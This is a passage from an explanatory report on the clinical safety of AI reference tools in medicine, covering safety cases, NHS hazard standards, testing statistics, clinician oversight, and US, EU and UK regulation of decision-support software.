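Surveys tend to measure whether doctors use AI, which is easier for them to answer than how carefully they read its output. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that 81% of nearly 1,700 physicians in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023. That figure covers every kind of professional use and doesn't distinguish physicians who open the links in AI answers from those who don't.

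Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic that researchers rarely measure how often clinicians check an answer against a source or their own reasoning, or whether they keep checking as they come to trust the tool. The number of queries or users does not show what share of answers clinicians verify.

Vendors could partly measure how often physicians check the tool's answers by logging clicks on citations, but a click shows only that someone opened the page. A physician might see from the title that a guideline is genuine but miss the condition that excludes her patient. The logs would also omit checks made elsewhere, such as looking up a dose in UpToDate or asking a pharmacist.

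A low click rate is not necessarily alarming if clinicians open sources for the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose they open sources for 20% of answers, choosing those that surprise them. They would probably catch a tenfold overdose but miss the 2.5 mg dose of apixaban, which would not look unusual. The useful figure is how often clinicians open the source when the answer is wrong. Calculating it would require reviewing a sample of answers and matching them to the clicks.

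Regular use may also make it harder for clinicians to check a tool's answers against memory. Bihorac describes a brain-scanning experiment at University College London in which 36 young adults looked at sets of pictures. They were told to remember some sets for a test, to forget others because there would be no test, and to expect a reminder for the rest. A computer model trained to tell remembering from forgetting in the scans classified as forgetting 76% of the moments when people expected a reminder. Remembering pictures for a few moments is very different from knowing a drug's dosing rules, so this is only weak evidence about clinicians. But a physician who stops memorising doses because the tool is always available will have less to compare its answers with.

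### Why incident reports and lawsuits miss these errors

Suppose the 82-year-old woman takes 2.5 mg of apixaban for eight months and then has a stroke. The hospital first has to ask whether the stroke was avoidable, since some patients have one on the full dose. Someone who checks the prescription and sees that the dose was too low may find "reduced for age and kidney function" in the notes, and would naturally conclude that the physician misremembered the rule.

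The clinician's question is stored on OpenEvidence's servers, outside the hospital's record, and she may not remember asking it. If an investigator found it, the log would show the tool's answer but not whether she followed it or had already decided on 2.5 mg. The Kenyan audit could trace harmful recommendations into patients' notes only because the software saved the notes before and after the advice. The patient probably couldn't tell an investigator what happened either.

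Errors are easier to find when they leave obvious signs in the record. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Uncovering a Health Record Error With a Nationwide Impact* describes a hospital pharmacist who noticed ticagrelor and atorvastatin on a patient's medication list with no apparent reason for either. She confirmed that the patient did not take them. The next day she found a second patient whose list included four drugs that nobody had prescribed. Two odd lists in two days suggested a fault in the system, which turned out to have nationwide impact. She probably would not have noticed two patients on slightly low doses of apixaban with plausible explanations in their notes.

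Lawsuits are also unlikely to reveal the tool's role. Richard Anderson, chairman of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said on a *Medical Economics* podcast that if a doctor follows an AI recommendation that departs from the standard of care and the outcome is bad, the doctor has by definition violated that standard. The patient's lawyer can therefore win by proving that a dose was wrong, without asking where it came from. A doctor who expects to be blamed for following the tool also has little reason to mention it in the notes.

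Legal action over medical AI can arise without an injury. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records. The state had alleged that the company put patient safety at risk by overpromising accuracy, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. Neither this case nor the Wisconsin one shows that an AI clinical reference tool injured a patient, because the Pieces software is not a reference tool and the Wisconsin errors seem to have come from test questions.

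A lack of reported injuries is less reassuring if few injuries would be reported. The worked example used an invented rate of 120 injuries per million answers. At that rate, the 271 million questions in the *JAMA* study would lead to about 32,500 injuries, or one for every 29 clinicians over two and a half years. This is an illustration, not an estimate. If hospitals recognised half of these injuries as avoidable, traced a fifth of those to an AI answer, and reported a tenth of the ones they traced, there would be about 325 reports nationwide. If they traced only 1% to an AI answer, there would be about 16.

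## Safety cases for clinical AI

A hospital considering an AI clinical reference tool can look at benchmark scores, planted-error experiments, a few trials and some case reports. None of these alone shows whether the tool is safe enough for that hospital, so somebody has to combine them and decide. A safety case does this through a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers use the word assurance for the wider work of producing justified confidence in a system's safety.

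*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

Suppose a company builds a dosing tool for one hospital. The top claim in its safety case might be that the tool is acceptably safe for the hospital's physicians to use when looking up adult doses of 60 common drugs. The context states what the claim depends on, such as the model version, the indexed documents, the pharmacists who review prescriptions and the acceptable level of risk. If a children's ward starts using the tool, the argument no longer applies, even though its test results are still true.

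The company then breaks the top claim into sub-claims, often one for each hazard. For example, one sub-claim might be that the tool very rarely shows an outdated dose. The company supports each sub-claim with evidence, such as test results, audit reports or logs.

A safety case can easily omit the reasoning that connects its evidence to its claims. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats this reasoning as a separate part, called the argument. Suppose the tool answered 300 test questions without a severe error, and the company concludes that severe errors will be rare on the wards. That conclusion follows only if the test questions resemble those the hospital's physicians ask, the markers could recognise a severe error, and nobody has changed the model since. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for an advanced AI model because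 it puts evidence directly under a claim, with no argument in between.

Safety engineers call a doubt that could undermine the argument a defeater. For example, pharmacists may have written the 300 questions and always included the patient's weight, which busy physicians leave out. The test results would be correct, but they would be weak evidence of how well the tool answers physicians' questions. The company could address this doubt by testing the tool on questions from physicians, or by making it prompt for the weight.

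Some risk always remains, and a named person or organisation, the risk owner, decides whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues write that this decision usually comes after trying to eliminate the hazard and then making it less likely or less severe. British safety regulation expects the owner to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

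### How the English NHS does it

The NHS in England has two standards for the clinical safety of health software, both from 2009. DCB0129 is for the companies that make the software, and DCB0160 is for the hospitals, general practices and care providers that use it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

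The maker appoints a clinician trained in risk management as clinical safety officer to oversee the work. The maker lists the system's hazards, rates the risk of each one, adds controls and rates the risk again. It records the hazards, ratings and controls in a hazard log, which it keeps up to date. The clinical safety case report summarises the safety argument and evidence for the hospital.

The hospital has its own safety officer and does a similar analysis of its wards, staff and other software. The maker can show that the index contains current drug labels, but only the hospital knows whether a pharmacist reviews prescriptions on a Sunday night. If the maker's log lists a pharmacist's review as a control, the hospital has to confirm that the review takes place.

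In the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers an NHS standard for exchanging patient data, staff record each hazard with its controls, supporting evidence and unfinished actions, and the safety officer approves every version. The NHS's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* describes another safety case, for the interface between decision-support software and other systems. Such an interface deserves its own analysis because it can fail even when the programs on both sides work, as the one between the QRISK2 calculator and patient records did.

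To rate a hazard, analysts choose one of five levels of severity and one of five levels of likelihood, then read the risk from a grid. This one is from NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
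| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

"Major" includes one death or one permanent, life-changing disability, and "catastrophic" means that several patients die or are disabled in this way. Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical, and a 2 when the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit. A 1 needs no further action.

The grid works poorly for a tool that answers huge numbers of questions, because its likelihood levels are words with no stated unit, such as per answer or per year. The earlier worked example had 120 injuries per million answers, or about 1 in 8,300. An analyst could fairly call that likelihood very low, so if the injury is a disabling stroke, the rating is 2, which is tolerable. But a hospital whose clinicians ask 100,000 questions a year should expect 12 such strokes in that time. Measured over a year,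 the likelihood is very high and the rating is 5, which is unacceptable.

Analysts also disagree about the first risk rating. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), a consultancy's commentary, points out that the standards never define "existing controls", the safeguards that analysts take into account in that rating. Hazard logs therefore vary enormously between organisations. One company might count the physician's judgement as an existing control and rate a hazard 2, while another doesn't count it, rates the same hazard 4, and has to redesign its product. White (2019) argued in a University of York thesis, *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*, that even the word "hazard" causes trouble.

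NHS England is reviewing the standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025. According to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England accepts that the current standards don't adequately address the risks of AI. Every focus group wanted to keep mandatory requirements and found important gaps, including in AI governance.

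### What AI changes

Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input, so a test result holds until somebody changes the program. An LLM can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its developers discover much of what it can do and how it fails only after training it. Lee and colleagues point out that companies selling AI products often don't control the models inside them. This may be the hardest problem for vendors of reference tools. If the developer updates the model, the vendor's evidence applies only to the previous version.

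Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning model. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence that an assessor can trace to a hazard. For example, the hazard of an outdated dose might lead to a requirement that the tool follow the current label in every test about a recently revised drug. That requirement determines which documents the developers need and which tests they run.

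NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS to medicine. It recommends involving clinicians from the start, because engineers alone are unlikely to identify all the hazards. One technique is to go through the flow of information with prompt words such as "incorrect", "late" and "omission", asking how each kind of failure would affect the patient. The guidance also warns that a model can score well overall and still be unsafe because it does badly on rare conditions. It tells makers to consider automation bias when they write safety requirements, and to agree with the hospital on who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it. If a maker says it can monitor safety without the hospital's help, the guidance advises asking for clear evidence.

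AMLAS only partly fits a reference tool. A vendor that uses a model from OpenAI or Google can't inspect the training data or document the training process. The vendor could still apply the data stage to its own index by showing that the documents are current, complete and relevant to the hospital's patients, and it can test the finished product.

### The sepsis case study

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to a system called the AI Clinician. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection in which organs fail, by choosing among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinical experts helped to define four hazardous decisions:

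- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient whose low pressures suggest too little blood volume
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient who probably has too much fluid already

The researchers compared the AI Clinician's choices with those of doctors at 984,269 points in old intensive-care records. The doctors had made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 of these points, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician chose one at 20,079. The team then retrained it with a penalty for each hazardous decision, and the number fell to 18,929, 12% lower than the doctors' figure. The team estimated that this change only slightly reduced the system's expected benefit to patients.

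The definitions of a hazardous decision are debatable. When blood pressure was very low, doctors chose the "hazardous" option of little or no treatment 53.7% of the time. Some of them were probably right, for instance because the patient was dying and had stopped active treatment, which the records don't always show. The penalty also discouraged hazardous choices without forbidding them, so a full safety case would have to justify or block the 18,929 that remained. The comparison used past records, so it can't show whether patients would have done better. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient. Their study did not cover AMLAS's steps on data management or testing in the field. The team had dealt with data management in its original paper on the AI Clinician, and they think field testing should follow further tests on past records.

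The procedure would still be useful for a reference tool. Developers can define dangerous answers in advance, count them, compare the count with that of unaided clinicians, change the design and count again. This would be harder than it was for the AI Clinician, which had 25 possible outputs, because a reference tool can write anything.

### The BIG Argument and explainability

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Paterson, 2025), also from York, proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" safety case that covers the whole system around an AI model. It is meant for general-purpose models as well as narrow ones, with effort in proportion to the risk. For a reference tool, the whole system would include the search index, the screen, the physician's working conditions and the pharmacist's check. AMLAS could support the claims about the model within that case.

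*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes extra evidence for AI makers to include in the documents that the NHS already requires. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, calls the proposal the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF). It sets five points for adding evidence about how a model reaches its outputs: identifying hazards, verifying the design, evaluating it with clinicians, justifying its release and monitoring it afterwards.

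Developers of software that predicts sepsis can calculate how much each measurement contributes to the prediction. If the software relied mainly on whether a doctor had already ordered a blood test, it might give no warning for patients whom no doctor suspected of having sepsis, and the team could enter that in the hazard log. After release, the team would watch for changes in what the software relies on.

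Explaining outputs is harder with language models. For these, ECSF suggests measures such as tracing the model's rationale and summarising its chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. That text may not reflect what produced the answer. ECSF is a conceptual proposal, which Gigiu illustrates with a simulated sepsis system. Explanations do little good if clinicians can't use them to catch mistakes. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced a biased AI restored little of their lost accuracy. For a reference tool, the most useful explanation is probably the exact source passage behind each statement, because a physician can compare the two.

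### Three hazards of a dosing tool

The invented company's dosing tool covers 60 drugs, for adults only. It reads the hospital's patient records and retrieves its answers from an index of drug labels. The ratings below are invented. The company rates likelihood over a year of use at the hospital.

| | Outdated dose | Missing contraindication | Wrong patient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A maximum dose that the label has since lowered | The right dose of trimethoprim, with no warning for a patient on methotrexate | 2.5 mg of apixaban for the 82-year-old who should take 5 mg |
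| First rating | Catastrophic, medium: 4 | Major, medium: 3 | Major, high: 4 |
| Design controls | Remove old labels; ask test questions daily; switch off any drug that fails | Attach warnings from a drug database to every answer, without using AI | Require age, weight, creatinine and diagnosis; calculate the dose with ordinary code |
| Clinician's check | Reads the label's date; the company counts no benefit | Notices that a warning is missing; the company counts no benefit | Confirms the four values on screen; the company counts the measured benefit |
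| Evidence | Tests on every label revised in the past two years; index records | Automated comparison of answers with the database; pharmacists' review of a sample | Tests on both sides of every threshold; trial with wrong values planted in records |
| Remaining risk | Major, very low: 2 | Major, low: 3 | Major, very low: 2 |
| Reopens the case | New source of labels; a failed daily test | New database; new model; a missed warning in use | Changed dosing rule; new record system; use for children |

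The outdated dose is initially rated catastrophic because every physician who asks about the drug could get the same wrong answer. On the NHS grid, a catastrophic hazard never rates below 3, however unlikely it is, so the company also has to reduce the number of patients affected. Daily test questions do this by limiting how long a fault can last. The lower severity rating assumes that one day's wrong answers would seriously injure at most one patient, and the hospital's safety officer should challenge that assumption for drugs that many patients take.

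The missing contraindication is the hardest of these hazards to control. Trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, can cause fatal bone-marrow failure in someone who takes methotrexate, a drug for arthritis and some cancers. The attached warnings lower the likelihood from medium to low, but a major hazard rates 3 on the grid at both levels. The hospital can accept a 3 only if reducing the risk further is impractical. Further reduction is practical here, because the hospital could set its prescribing software to block the most dangerous combinations, or the company could remove a few high-risk drugs from the tool. The safety case should stay open until they have done one or the other.

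The best way to prevent the tool from giving a dose meant for a different patient group is to calculate the dose with ordinary code instead of the language model. Ordinary code can apply the two-out-of-three rule for apixaban, and developers can test all eight combinations of values just above and below the three thresholds. The code can still give a wrong dose if the weight in the record is two years old or the physician selects the wrong diagnosis. The screen therefore shows the values and prompts the physician to confirm them, and a new record system requires another review of the safety case.

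### How much testing can support

A tool may make severe errors even if a company's test finds none. If the tool makes severe errors at a rate *p*, and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance would be even lower at a higher rate, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of cases without a severe error gives a quick approximation of this bound.

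To support a claim of no more than 1 severe error in 10,000 answers, the company needs to test about 30,000 answers and find no severe errors. If three physicians spend five minutes each on every answer, marking them takes 7,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. If the tool makes a single severe error, the company needs about 47,000 answers in total.

A tool that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. With a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 74%. A company that wants to be reasonably sure of passing therefore needs a tool with an error rate roughly a tenth of the target.

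These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose testers write 30 questions and reword each one nine times to make 300. If the tool always gets the ten versions of a question all right or all wrong, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is nearly 10%. The triage test of OpenEvidence has a similar weakness.

The test questions must also be representative of those physicians ask. If a tool makes no errors on 300 questions, but only 12 of them concern patients with severe kidney disease, the upper bound on the error rate for that group alone is about 22%. After correcting the tool's mistakes, developers can rerun the same questions to check whether the corrections worked, but they need new questions to estimate the error rate. A new model needs new tests unless the company can argue that the old results still apply.

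Automated marking makes large tests practical when the right answer is clear-cut. A program can check whether 30,000 answers include the methotrexate warning, but it can't as easily assess whether the advice suits a frail patient with four illnesses. An error in the marking program could also hide the tool's errors.

For rare, severe harm, testing a tool's answers can provide only part of the safety argument. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. In the dosing example, moving the apixaban rule into ordinary code justifies more confidence than another few hundred error-free answers from a language model.

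### Does the clinician's review count?

A company may rely on clinicians to catch errors that its testing can't rule out. If it tests 300 cases and finds no severe errors, it can claim a severe-error rate of at most about 1%. To claim that at most 1 answer in 10,000 contains a severe error that the clinician misses, it needs clinicians to catch 99% of severe errors. The junior clinicians in the *npj Digital Medicine* study found 15.8% of hallucinations.

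Vendors and many clinicians regard human review of a tool's output as a real safeguard. A trained professional makes the decision, is accountable for it, and can examine the patient. She may also know that the recorded weight is wrong or that the patient has bled before. Medicine has always depended on this judgement, since textbooks and edited references contain mistakes too. If analysts assumed that clinicians caught no errors, they might have to call every reference book unacceptably dangerous.

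Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter took the opposing view in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (*JAMA*, 2024), arguing that vigilance is a weak barrier against AI errors. The planted-error experiments support them. The problem may get worse as tools improve because, as Wu and colleagues note, high accuracy can increase the risk that clinicians miss the remaining errors and accept them. Accountability doesn't solve this, because it mostly takes effect after the patient has been harmed, and a physician who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to look for it.

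Those who trust clinicians to catch errors can reply that experiments with written cases exaggerate the weakness of clinician oversight, because nobody's health is at stake. A physician who looks up a dose has also already thought about the patient, unlike a guard who watches a screen all night for a rare event.

The sceptics can respond to the comparison with textbooks that a physician using a textbook applies the dosing rule herself, whereas an AI tool has already applied it. They can also argue that vendors have less reason to improve a design if the safety case assumes that somebody else will catch the mistakes.

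The sceptics have the better case on what belongs in a hazard log. The risk rating depends only on how often the physician catches a wrong answer, not on whether she is responsible for the decision. Her review should count as a control to the extent that someone has measured how well it catches the kinds of errors the tool makes, in conditions like those on the ward. The review may deserve considerable credit when she confirms four values on a screen, but it deserves very little when the error is an omission that leaves nothing on the screen to question. A pharmacist's check of the dose deserves no credit if it relies on the same tool.

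A hospital can find out how much it relies on clinicians' review by rating every hazard with and without that review. In the dosing example, suppose the company had added no database warnings and had assumed that physicians would remember the danger of methotrexate. It could then have lowered the likelihood from medium to very low, and the rating from 3 to 2, without changing the product. A second rating without the physician's review would have stayed at 3, showing that the lower rating depended on that assumption.

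### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

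A hospital could make the same mistake with an AI reference tool. If thousands of its doctors have used the tool for a year and nobody has reported an injury, the people who write the safety case may take this as proof that the tool is safe, even though incident reports would miss most injuries of this kind.

Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document written to approve a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to safety cases for advanced AI on related grounds and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. Work on it starts with the hazards, before the design is final, and continues until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues accept that a case written just before release to justify a finished product can easily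 become paper safety.

Some AI researchers want reviewers to read a "risk case", which sets out why the system may be dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the idea began as a replacement for safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. A smaller step would be to ask a pharmacist who had no part in choosing the dosing tool to list the defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong. The pharmacist would be more likely than the tool's developers to ask what happens when a patient's methotrexate prescription comes from another hospital and doesn't appear in the record.

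Outside checks would help too. Under the NHS method, the maker's own safety officer approves its hazard log. The NHS focus groups considered current compliance checks insufficient and wanted clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine safety cases for AI, and that a shared registry keep each approved version. A hospital could then see what had changed since the last version and whether another product handled the same hazard better.

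They also want developers to link claims to live measurements, so that the safety case stays current as the system changes. For the dosing tool, a failed daily test could automatically mark the claim about outdated doses as unsupported. This would catch only faults that the daily questions cover. If physicians began asking about a new use of an old drug, the tool could give them wrong answers and still pass the daily tests, because nobody had thought to include questions about that use.

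## Laws, standards and monitoring after release

A company may write a safety case because a hospital wants one, or because a law or standard requires it. The legal duties for an AI clinical reference tool depend mainly on whether it counts as a medical device. US law exempts many decision-support tools for doctors. The EU has no equivalent exemption, and England adds NHS standards to the UK's device rules.

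### Four conditions in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, a US law called the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded decision support from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The agency explains how it interprets them in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. In short, the maker must intend the software to:

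1. avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing
2. display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or from sources such as studies and guidelines
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
4. let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software

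A company normally decides for itself whether its product meets these conditions. The guidance is not binding, and none of its examples is a tool that generates text answers to open-ended questions, so vendors have to reason by analogy. The third condition covers only software for health professionals, so software that gives recommendations to patients is a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products, however.

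Most text-based reference tools meet the first two conditions easily, but connecting them to patient records could change that. The FDA treats the frequent readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. It does not generally treat separate measurements from clinic visits that way, so OpenEvidence's use of past blood pressure readings should be acceptable.

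The third condition is harder to apply to a dosing question. In the FDA's view, software fails it by giving a specific treatment instruction rather than options to consider. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The 82-year-old woman's label dose of apixaban is 5 mg twice a day, so this policy could cover a tool that recommends only that dose. Nobody has to check beforehand that the single dose a tool recommends is the appropriate one.

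If a tool meets all four conditions, its maker does not need FDA review before release. Unlike a device maker, it also does not have to report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries that the product may have caused. The health secretary can still bring a type of software back under device law after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The 2026 revision was meant to loosen the rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that were not in the law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They note that the agency did not seek public comment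 first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

### A cited answer and the fourth condition

Suppose a tool answers the apixaban question with "Reduce to 2.5 mg twice daily because of her age and kidney impairment" and links to the current US label. The FDA recommends giving the physician several kinds of information for reviewing the basis of such advice. One is an identified source, such as a guideline with its date or version, and the link to the label serves this purpose well.

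The answer handles the patient's data poorly. The FDA recommends telling the user which inputs the software needs and whether any are missing. It also says that showing how the software matched a patient to a guideline's criteria helps the user understand the recommendation. If the answer had listed the three criteria for a lower dose, marked age as met, and marked weight and creatinine as unknown, the physician could have spotted the mistake quickly.

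The FDA also recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the data it used and the results of clinical studies. A vendor that builds on another company's LLM may not know what data the model was trained on. How serious this is depends on what counts as the "basis" of a recommendation. The vendor can argue that the basis is the drug label, which the physician can read. A critic can reply that the basis also includes how the software chose and summarized passages, which the physician cannot see.

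Two of the FDA's examples suggest that citations are necessary but not always enough. In the first, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The FDA treats it as exempt because users can see how the maker selected the studies, read the full reports, and find the studies that best match the patient. In the second, software ranks treatments for depression in a similar way but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so the FDA considers it a device. By analogy, a reference tool that links only to abstracts, or gives ten references without showing which one supports the dose it states, may not qualify for the exemption.

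A tool that clearly meets the fourth condition may still be unsafe, because the condition concerns whether clinicians can review an answer, not how often they do so or how many errors they catch. The junior clinicians who missed most of the hallucinations had the text in front of them. Clinicians also cannot review a guideline that the search did not find.

The FDA says that automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It does not accept that software intended for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because of this bias and because users would have too little time to review the basis for its recommendations. But clinicians may use a general reference tool in an emergency even if its maker did not intend that, as the night shift at Mount Sinai did.

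### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. Software that recommends a dose for a particular patient usually qualifies, even if the doctor can review its sources, but an electronic textbook does not. As adopted in 2017, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in those classes before they go on sale. The maker must then monitor the device in use and report serious incidents.

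The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI tool that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Stand-alone systems are those used in fields such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the August 2028 date applies to reference tools that count as medical devices.

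Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the amending law appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline of 2 August. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment systems. It also lets the European Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection.

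The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component", an AI part that can make a larger product high-risk, to exclude AI that only assists users. A chatbot that explains a scanner's menus would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but a reference tool that is itself the device should still be covered.

### Device rules and NHS standards in the United Kingdom

Under Great Britain's device rules, which are based on older EU law, some decision-support software falls into class I, the lowest risk class. The maker of a class I device normally declares for itself that the product meets the requirements, then registers it with the MHRA. iatroX, a British vendor, says its clinical reference tool is registered in this class. Registration gives the MHRA a record of the product and who is responsible for it, but it is not an approval.

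The NHS safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, apply in England whether or not the software is a medical device. NHS England issues them under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which originally required organisations providing publicly funded care to "have regard to" such standards. Laws passed in 2022 and 2025 provide for strengthening this duty and extending it to technology suppliers. Hospitals also enforce the standards by refusing to buy software without a safety case, but they cannot do this with a free website that a doctor opens on her own phone.

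The MHRA has been using its AI Airlock to test how its rules should apply to AI. In this regulatory sandbox, companies and the regulator work through the problems of real products under supervision. According to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026), the second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and aimed to establish ways of governing AI devices before formal approval. The lessons may shape future rules, but taking part does not certify a product as safe.

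### OpenEvidence's withdrawal from Europe

OpenEvidence blocked access from the EU and the UK in 2026. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* dates the first report to 28 April. In a notice to visitors, reproduced by HLRnet, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about AI in both places and named the EU AI Act among other rules.

The notice confirms that the company withdrew, but it gives only the company's own explanation. *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence* (Di Bello and Angioni, 2026) describes the case as a sign of regulatory and commercial friction, not proof that the AI Act caused the withdrawal. The Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it does not apply in Britain and its high-risk duties had not yet begun in April. EU medical device law was already in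 force, and the company would have found it difficult to keep its product outside that law while marketing it as decision support.

### Advice to hospitals

US hospitals can fill some of the gaps in the law. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The voluntary guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, checks for risk and bias, and staff training. Joyce and colleagues note that its definition of safety events includes unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses, so a hospital need not wait for an injury before reporting a problem.

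In a paper published by Duke University in March 2026, Joyce and colleagues recommend that each hospital keep a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, recording its purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it. Under their proposal, a deployment team, including someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the technology, tests the tool and writes a plan for managing its risks. A separate governance team then reviews that work, and ideally the two teams share no members.

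Local testing should use the hospital's own patients and working conditions where possible. For a general-purpose tool, the deployment team has to define the range of uses and test across it, which is a lot of work for software that answers any medical question. The team also sets limits in advance, such as an error rate that would trigger a pause, and plans what clinicians will use if the hospital switches the tool off.

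Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary form for reporting safety events. When someone ticks it, a clinician with AI expertise and a member of the central AI governance team join the investigation. Staff record near misses as well as injuries, and a dashboard tracks events by tool, location and severity. Problems that are not safety events, such as an awkward screen, go into a separate repository.

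A flag could greatly increase the number of reports, but probably not enough for one hospital's staff to recognise a pattern. The hospital in the earlier example had 12 injuries a year from 100,000 questions. If its staff recognised, traced and reported injuries at the rates assumed for the nationwide illustration, it would file about one report every eight years. If the flag raised the tracing and reporting rates to one half each, it would file three reports every two years. At that rate, 500 similar hospitals would together file 750 reports a year, which would make a pattern easier to recognise.

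Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to share what they learn. They cite an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at many sites and can reveal trends sooner than a single hospital could. They also suggest legal protection for organisations that share safety information, since fear of lawsuits discourages reporting.

The paper's recommendations come from a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators, so they describe what experts consider good practice but do not show that an inventory or a flag prevents injuries. The paper also says that no set of patient-safety practices for clinical AI has yet been widely adopted, and that many hospitals lack the necessary expertise.

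### Tools that the hospital never bought

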